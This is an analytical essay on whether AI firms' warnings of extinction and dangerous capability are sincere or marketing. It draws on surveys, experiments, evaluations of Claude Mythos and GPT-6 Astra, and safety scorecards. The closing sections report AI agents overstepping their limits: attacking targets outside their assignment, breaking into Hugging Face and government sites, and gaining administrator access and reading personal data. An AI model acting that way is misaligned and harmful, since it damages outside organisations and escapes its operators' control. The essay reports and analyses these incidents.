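In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but within a few years decided that it was likely to be disastrous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

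Altman praised Bostrom's book in a blog post some months before he helped found OpenAI in December 2015, and Anthropic was founded later. Fear of AI helped create these companies, so they can't have invented it to sell their products. They could still have amplified it, because an old idea spreads faster when companies and rich donors pay people to work on it.

The best evidence against a purely commercial explanation comes from scientists with little to gain. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio stayed in academia and later founded a non-profit, LawZero, to work on safer AI. LawZero has received money from Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, but Bengio was already warning about AI before it did.

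A larger group of scientists is also worried. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey by AI Impacts, a research project that has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most invitees didn't reply, and some respondents work for AI companies, so these percentages may be too high. But a few companies' marketing seems unlikely to explain most of that worry, since AI researchers are well placed to recognise exaggeration about their field.

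## Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics such as AlgorithmWatch say that talking about extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Many scientists do fear extinction, but that doesn't refute this criticism, because even a true warning can distract people from other problems.

### The argument step by step

Critics have mostly made this argument in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated it as two premises and a conclusion:

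1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies focus public debate on future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

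The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to show that both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

The critics' case is weakest where it attributes the industry's funding and its executives' prominence to warnings of extinction. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings, and it probably increased fear of extinction too. AI executives' power explains their prominence in policy discussions better than their warnings do, since tobacco and energy executives also dominated such discussions, and they usually played down the risks.

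Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for the third effect, but their examples aren't convincing. In one, Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline. In another, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators. A company could respond as Google did, or face the accusations OpenAI faced, and still prefer to discuss extinction when it meets legislators.

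The evidence on legislation is better. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. However, even a vetoed bill takes up a legislature's time.

The second premise holds only if attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady, judging by Google searches, and that ethics organisations were still receiving money. This shows that present harms didn't disappear from view, but interest in them might have grown faster without talk of extinction. They concede that some distraction is possible. Someone worried about bias might want to spend money cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

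It also argues that distraction would be a risky strategy for companies, because frightened voters and politicians may want more regulation now. This is a good objection to the claim that the warnings are a deliberate diversion, but it is weaker if companies can get rules that apply only to more capable future models. Writing in early 2025, Swoboda and colleagues thought politicians weren't taking that approach. The capability thresholds in Amodei's 2026 plan come closer to it, although he also asked for tests and evaluators that would affect companies sooner. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer.

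### What headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

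The table gives the effects of the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
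| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics. Its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it would be wrong to dismiss it. But the third and largest study didn't reproduce it. That study's P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

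Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of both about the same. That is odd if they took the question literally, since extinction would be worse than biased hiring. They may have given similar scores to anything that sounded serious.

The researchers don't seem to have hoped for this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" in the post announcing the result.

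A more serious limitation of the design is that the researchers reminded everyone of immediate harms by asking about them. A newspaper reader who sees a story about extinction gets no such reminder, and the story may have replaced one about deepfakes. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding or regulators' attention.

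### Worry and action

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered, randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extinction scored lowest on the lab's index of willingness to act, at 14, compared with 100 for environmental damage, 58 for job losses and 38 for harm to relationships.

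The essay doesn't explain how the lab calculated the index. Since the top score is exactly 100, the scale is probably relative, meaning that extinction had 14% of the effect of environmental damage, not that 14% of people would act. If so, we can't tell from the scores how large the gap is in absolute terms. If reading about environmental damage made people ten percentage points more willing to act, reading about extinction would add 1.4 points. If reading about environmental damage added only one point, the difference would hardly matter.

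By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were also more likely to act on current harms or harms to others they felt responsible for. The lab had raised money from the Climate Emergency Fund, among others, according to its funding proposal (Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*). Random assignment protects against much of the bias this funding could cause, but the choice of texts still matters, because a vivid passage about water shortages could prompt more action than a dull one about extinction.

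*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests reasons that messages about extinction might do badly. As the LessWrong essay summarises them, people avoid thinking about death, find exponential change hard to imagine, and see no role for themselves in a story where everybody dies.

The essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a small-town petition against a Pennsylvania data center that collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition is much easier than going to a march. PauseAI (2026) also organised the march with Pull the Plug and other groups that campaign on existing harms, so it is a poor test of the extinction message and better evidence that the two causes can work together.

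If these results are right, extinction is a poor subject for a company that wants the public to demand licences. But they also suggest a more cynical possibility, that a company that wanted the public to do nothing would prefer to discuss the danger least likely to make people act. The Zurich experiments don't rule this out, because people could remain just as worried about data centers while hearing less about how to oppose them.

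### Do people trust the companies?

Polls offer little sign that executives' warnings have made people trust them to manage the danger. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026, eight days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Of those polled, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Many lacked confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. British opinion seems similar. Two-thirds of respondents to a King's College London survey wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

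In the American poll, 55% thought slowing down AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. As reported, the poll did not cover whether executives believe their own warnings. Someone who wants a slowdown may trust Amodei, or may think he is a hypocrite but right about the risk.

How many people say they believe in the danger depends heavily on the question. In a Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 Americans in October 2025, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Yet the LessWrong essay cites Seismic Foundation research on more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The two studies covered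 different countries and probably used different wording, so these figures don't show whether the warnings are working.

People still fear AI's nearer harms after three years of talk about extinction. In Chapman University's spring 2026 survey of American fears, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh (Marketplace, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, 2026). AI's harm to the environment, jobs and relationships also made the top 25. In September, the polling centre AP-NORC found growing concern about AI's environmental effects (Labow, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, 2026). Warnings of extinction may have slowed the growth of these fears, but they clearly haven't displaced them.

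### The press

Journalists and editors have complained about the attention extinction gets. In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the Washington Post published a critical article about elite universities' interest in an AI apocalypse, quoting critics who said proponents of the idea were obsessed with one catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, cites both pieces.

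Complaints like these aren't measurements of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British news headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage often has existential themes. But to show that such headlines displaced others, researchers would need to count stories about discrimination, deepfakes and similar harms before and after the warnings of May 2023.

The result could still be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had greatly increased interest in AI a few months earlier. Suppose a newspaper went from 100 stories a year about AI, 40 of them on present harms, to 1,000, with 200 on present harms. The share of stories on present harms would have halved, but the number would have grown fivefold. A critic could cite the smaller share as evidence of distraction, while a defender could reply that present harms had never had so much coverage.

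### Legislators and military AI

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears of human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though the committee didn't rule out catastrophe.

Legislatures have also worked on both present harms and catastrophic risks. In 2025 California passed SB 243, the first state law on AI companion chatbots, in the same session as SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk. Britain extended its Online Safety Act to chatbots after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make intimate deepfakes. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories about extinction shift governments towards speculative risks, but they describe the EU's AI Act as focused on present harms. The EU has since delayed and weakened key parts of the Act. This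 fits the critics' account but doesn't show that talk of extinction was the reason.

Experts haven't settled on a single danger to raise with legislators either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. The five-year limit probably favoured nearer risks over extinction.

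Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, raises an objection that is harder to answer. She objects that attention has returned to extinction while military AI already kills people. In a September 2026 Associated Press story that ran in the Los Angeles Times, she said companies are more comfortable discussing potential threats than warfare, mass surveillance, hacking incidents or the environmental effects of data centers.

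Her objection concerns what executives and officials discuss with each other, so it doesn't depend on whether readers of headlines worry less about bias. The present harm she raises involves deaths, so nobody can dismiss it as minor. The 2026 proposals give her objection some support. Amodei's five principles for a federal law don't mention military use, at least in HotAir's summary, and neither do the main commitments in the White House accord.

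Her point is less convincing for the other subjects on her list. Amodei's September essay cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down, so talk of catastrophe drew attention to a hacking incident. The LessWrong essay reports that more than 800 community groups were organising against data centers. Those groups had little need for executives to draw attention to the subject. Even on warfare, Anthropic had publicly refused to let its models control fully autonomous weapons and had lost government business over it.

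Legislators probably would not have restricted military AI in September 2026 even if nobody had mentioned extinction, since they had little time or political support for any new AI rules. The Congress that meets in January will be a better test, because hearings and staff time spent on frontier models will be unavailable for bills on autonomous weapons.

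## Were warnings about particular models borne out?

Outsiders can sometimes test AI companies' warnings about particular models, whereas nobody can check a warning of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true. Critics say that calling a model too dangerous to release is a way to advertise it. If they are right, tests should often show less danger than the companies warned of.

### GPT-2

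On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a version of the model that, according to MIT Technology Review, was 8% of the full size.

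OpenAI's announcement that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model was more tentative than its reputation suggests, and it didn't use the words "too dangerous." OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also reported that GPT-2 often needed several tries to write a good passage and sometimes described fires burning under water.

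*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that many academics thought the danger of GPT-2 was overblown, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had demonstrated the withheld model to selected news outlets, and its announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Others defended the decision to withhold it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make. The essay *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for release, but its author wasn't ready to say whether OpenAI should have released the model.

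In May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while universities and other partners studied the full model. In its August report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew by then of five other groups that had replicated the full model, and it had found no malicious use of the versions already public.

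OpenAI released the full model that November. Readers in a Cornell University survey had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available. Extremism researchers had shown they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

So GPT-2 could do at least some of what OpenAI feared, but hardly anyone seems to have used it that way. The staged release may have prevented some misuse, but it can't have prevented much if five other groups already had the model. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, doubted at the time that the staged release was useful for a model so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a precedent.

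OpenAI now partly agrees with its critics. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company as having treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected that this rewrote history, since the company had released the model in stages and many security experts had thanked it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, took a middle position. He wrote in an essay quoted by Willison (2024) that well-founded forecasts of AI's harms will come true at some point, but that "we have a poor record" of predicting when and at what scale.

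OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is the best example for people who think these warnings are advertising. But a premature warning can also be an honest mistake, and OpenAI said that it might be wrong, which a company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to do.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark, were among the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement.

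Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, which probably cost it less than that, since it presumably charges customers more than it spends running the model. It restricted sales of the model but did not give them up, because once the free credit ran out, the partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

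Anthropic offered much more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. It said Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated tool had tested five million times. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic also claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws, but 99% of them were still unfixed, and it hadn't said how many it had confirmed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic had a good reason to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret, but outsiders therefore couldn't check whether it had found thousands.

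### The accusation of marketing

Many of the people who mocked the announcement took the danger seriously. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) quoted David Sacks as saying that the world had "no choice" but to take the threat seriously, and that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos of the security startup Corridor acknowledged the threat from AI hackers but made fun of Anthropic for presenting such a dangerous product with "cutesy cartoons", which he compared to announcing the atomic bomb in a Calvin and Hobbes strip. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to "build buzz", but he expected that Anthropic's caution was warranted.

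Gary Marcus was more dismissive. A day after the announcement, he argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested the model against software with an important protection switched off, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models. He still thought the demonstration proved that governments needed to improve their regulation.

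### What outside tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had to break into systems and retrieve hidden pieces of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of them.

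The second test, The Last Ones, simulated an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous model. It failed on another network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment.

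The AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview soon afterwards. It published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

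With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement was real.

The tests were also easier than attacking most real networks, as Marcus said. The test networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. But many real networks are badly defended too, and the Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended ones once someone had given it access. The Institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

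### How long Anthropic was ahead

GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview's first result within weeks, which undermines any claim that only Anthropic could build such a model. It also limits what Anthropic could achieve by holding its model back, because its partners could use the delay to fix their software but couldn't count on it lasting long.

OpenAI's result also makes Anthropic's warning more believable, because OpenAI's model passed the same test and OpenAI had no interest in helping Anthropic's marketing. It is therefore hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger, though a critic could still say that it exaggerated its lead.

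Anthropic's lead was probably a bit larger than the table suggests. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, some people thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. At least for exploiting flaws, these results contradict Marcus's claim that the model was only an incremental improvement.

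Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding flaws, and the evidence for that is weaker. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE said that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, found one minor flaw and four false alarms in the results from Mythos Preview. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the tools he already had.

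Anthropic's partners were more enthusiastic. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The partners had received the model on favourable terms, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against hackers, so curl's maintainers are probably more neutral. But curl was an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already searched it for flaws.

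### "Scare, hype, release"

In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor. Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that anyone who paid could now use a model that had been too dangerous two months earlier. He accused Anthropic's founders of using the same tactic since GPT-2: "Scare, hype, release." He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen after the April announcement and that the world had not ended.

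Anthropic had said in April that it would release models of this class widely once it had tried out the necessary safeguards on a less dangerous model. A release with safeguards two months later is consistent with that plan. The Institute's results don't settle whether the safeguards were good enough, because they concern what the model can do when someone directs it to attack.

The lack of a disaster is also weak evidence about whether the warning was right. Anthropic's partners spent those two months fixing flaws, so we would expect few attacks whether the warning was exaggerated or was right and people acted on it. GPT-2 was easier to judge because other groups had copied it while OpenAI was still holding it back.

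### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave a more formal warning about GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026, when it announced that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. The company restricted the full abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. But OpenAI also promoted Astra as the state of the art in cybersecurity, so it was using the same ability as a warning and a selling point.

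The AI Security Institute reported on Astra four weeks later. According to The Next Web, the institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters for hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment, through software those targets relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

This result is much harder to explain as advertising. Customers might be impressed by a model that can break into a network when asked, but few would want one that does it unasked. The result is also closer to what people who warn of extinction fear, because it concerns whether a model stays within its instructions. This happened in a simulation, but in July OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, Hugging Face.

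### A trial in biology

Companies also warn that AI could help people make biological weapons, one of the four dangers for which Amodei proposed mandatory tests. A randomised trial published in February 2026 doesn't support that warning for models from mid-2025. Researchers gave 153 novices a sequence of laboratory tasks and allowed some to use these models, while the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

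If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent roughly four and five people. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI then runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. A trial this small would probably have missed the difference even if AI had doubled the success rate.

The models are also old by the standards of this field. The Institute estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Models' abilities in biology may not improve at the same rate, but results from mid-2025 models are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help someone with laboratory training.

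Still, the researchers measured whether people can do more with a model's help, which most tests leave out. In the simulated attacks, the models could carry out every step themselves. But in biology someone still has to do the laboratory work, and beginners may fail at it however good the model's advice is.

### What these tests can show

The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the Institute's task was to find out whether Mythos Preview was a real advance, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The results couldn't have revealed those motives, since either a sincere or a cynical company can publish an accurate warning. Only a warning that outsiders found to be false would suggest that the company had put marketing first, though it might simply have been wrong, as with GPT-2.

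The tests are also weak evidence about extinction. A model that can take over a small, undefended network is dangerous, but to threaten humanity it would have to defeat active defenders in many places at once. Andrew Ng calculated a risk of one in ten million. The hacking results are most relevant to one of his inputs, the 1% chance that a rogue system gains the means to wipe out humanity. If he raised that to 10% because of them, his total would still be only one in a million. Someone who also put the chance of a system going rogue at 10%, instead of Ng's 0.1%, would get one in ten thousand. The Institute's findings on Astra are also relevant to whether a system would go rogue, but attacking the wrong simulated target is far from having a goal that involves killing everyone.

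## How the leading firms have behaved

A company can be right about the dangers of its models and still handle them badly. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit", and added in November that it had given up revenue, or much of its lead, "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can check such claims against the promises companies have kept or broken, how they have dealt with accidents, and what they have given up to be cautious.

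### Scorecards

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, gathered evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The experts included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, who had the idea for the 2023 extinction statement. The table gives each company's overall grade, its score out of 4.3, and its grades in three of the six areas.

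| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

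These grades support Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals, though a C+ is too low to justify leaving a company unsupervised. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ for existential safety, which covers the danger their executives have warned governments about. The institute also found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match those companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. OpenAI's executives can override the internal group that advises them on safety. It is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind except the executives can stop a release.

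The institute campaigns on these issues, and two of its indicators reward companies for cooperating with it, one for answering the survey and the other for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. If the experts weighted every indicator in an area equally, these two would determine about a thirtieth of the overall score. Going from the worst to the best possible marks on both would then raise a company's score by only 0.14 points, about half the smallest gap between neighbours in the top four.

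Not answering the survey probably lowered companies' scores more than that, because they could have used it to describe practices they hadn't published. The four that didn't answer took the bottom four places. One of them, Mistral, said the framework didn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The experts also had to assume that official reports were true, so a company with thorough documents would score higher than an equally careful one with poor documents. The evidence ends on 3 June, before that summer's accidents became public.

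In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked whether 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero may mean only that a company kept its security arrangements secret, since the study scored what companies had disclosed. But there was probably also a lot to fix. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic says it has since found and repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

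### Promises to stop and promises to spend

In its first safety framework, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped that promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

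Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and made the promise anyway. The main change was that its models had come much closer to the point where it might have to keep the promise. Anthropic did badly on this fairly direct test of the "better us" premise that a careful company will stay careful when caution hurts its business.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and one of the institute's experts complained of a "moving goalpost". *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) notes that these voluntary promises began to erode before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

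OpenAI made a promise that was easier to measure. In July 2023 it set up a team for "superalignment", meaning the control of AI much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because the pledged amount would be only 2% of OpenAI's computing power if the total grew tenfold.

OpenAI seems not to have given its safety team even the computing power it had pledged. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, and Fortune relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI has never published figures showing that it kept the pledge. It dissolved the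 team less than a year after announcing it.

Anthropic published its change of policy, so critics could object to it. OpenAI didn't meet its pledge, and this became public only after employees left and talked about it. The difference matters to anyone deciding which company's statements to believe, though neither promise did much for safety.

The newest promise is to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. But Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in but withheld some access to protect their intellectual property. He also complained that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a different one as its real policy, which would mean the law requires it to follow only the first.

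Anthropic's private lobbying has also differed from its public position at least once. In February 2026 it opposed overriding state AI laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that in October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including parts of SB 53.

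In return, the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. Anthropic may have expected to improve the draft in negotiations, but it changed its position only after the public found out.

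### The accidents of 2026

In 2026, models from four leading companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. The table combines the dates in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* with other press reports.

| Developer and target | When it happened | How it came to light | When the public learned of the developer's role |
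|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | 21 July |
| OpenAI: US and Australian government websites | Summer, at least for the US sites | The evaluator Transluce revealed it | September |
| Anthropic: three organisations it didn't name | From April | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs | 30 July |
| Meta: one company | Not reported | Meta blamed a faulty set-up during tests by Irregular, a security startup | 5 August |
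| Google: three companies | May | The Wall Street Journal asked Google about it | 18 September |

Google has the worst record on disclosure, since it told the public only after four months and questions from a newspaper. OpenAI quickly accepted responsibility for attacking Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had noticed the attack first. According to the Los Angeles Times, Transluce had worked with OpenAI before exposing the break-ins at government sites. This counts in Transluce's favour against the criticism that evaluators are too close to the companies. Transluce was also careful about what it claimed. When agents tried to break into a Canadian government website, it said they behaved like OpenAI's but that it couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

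Anthropic does best in the table because it searched its own records, and it announced the results nine days after OpenAI's admission. But it had taken months to notice what its models were doing. The incidents described in its prospectus lasted 10 to 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In one of them, an early version of a model gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic blamed a testing partner's mistake and said it found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight. This is somewhat reassuring about the models, but Anthropic was still responsible for checking its partner's work.

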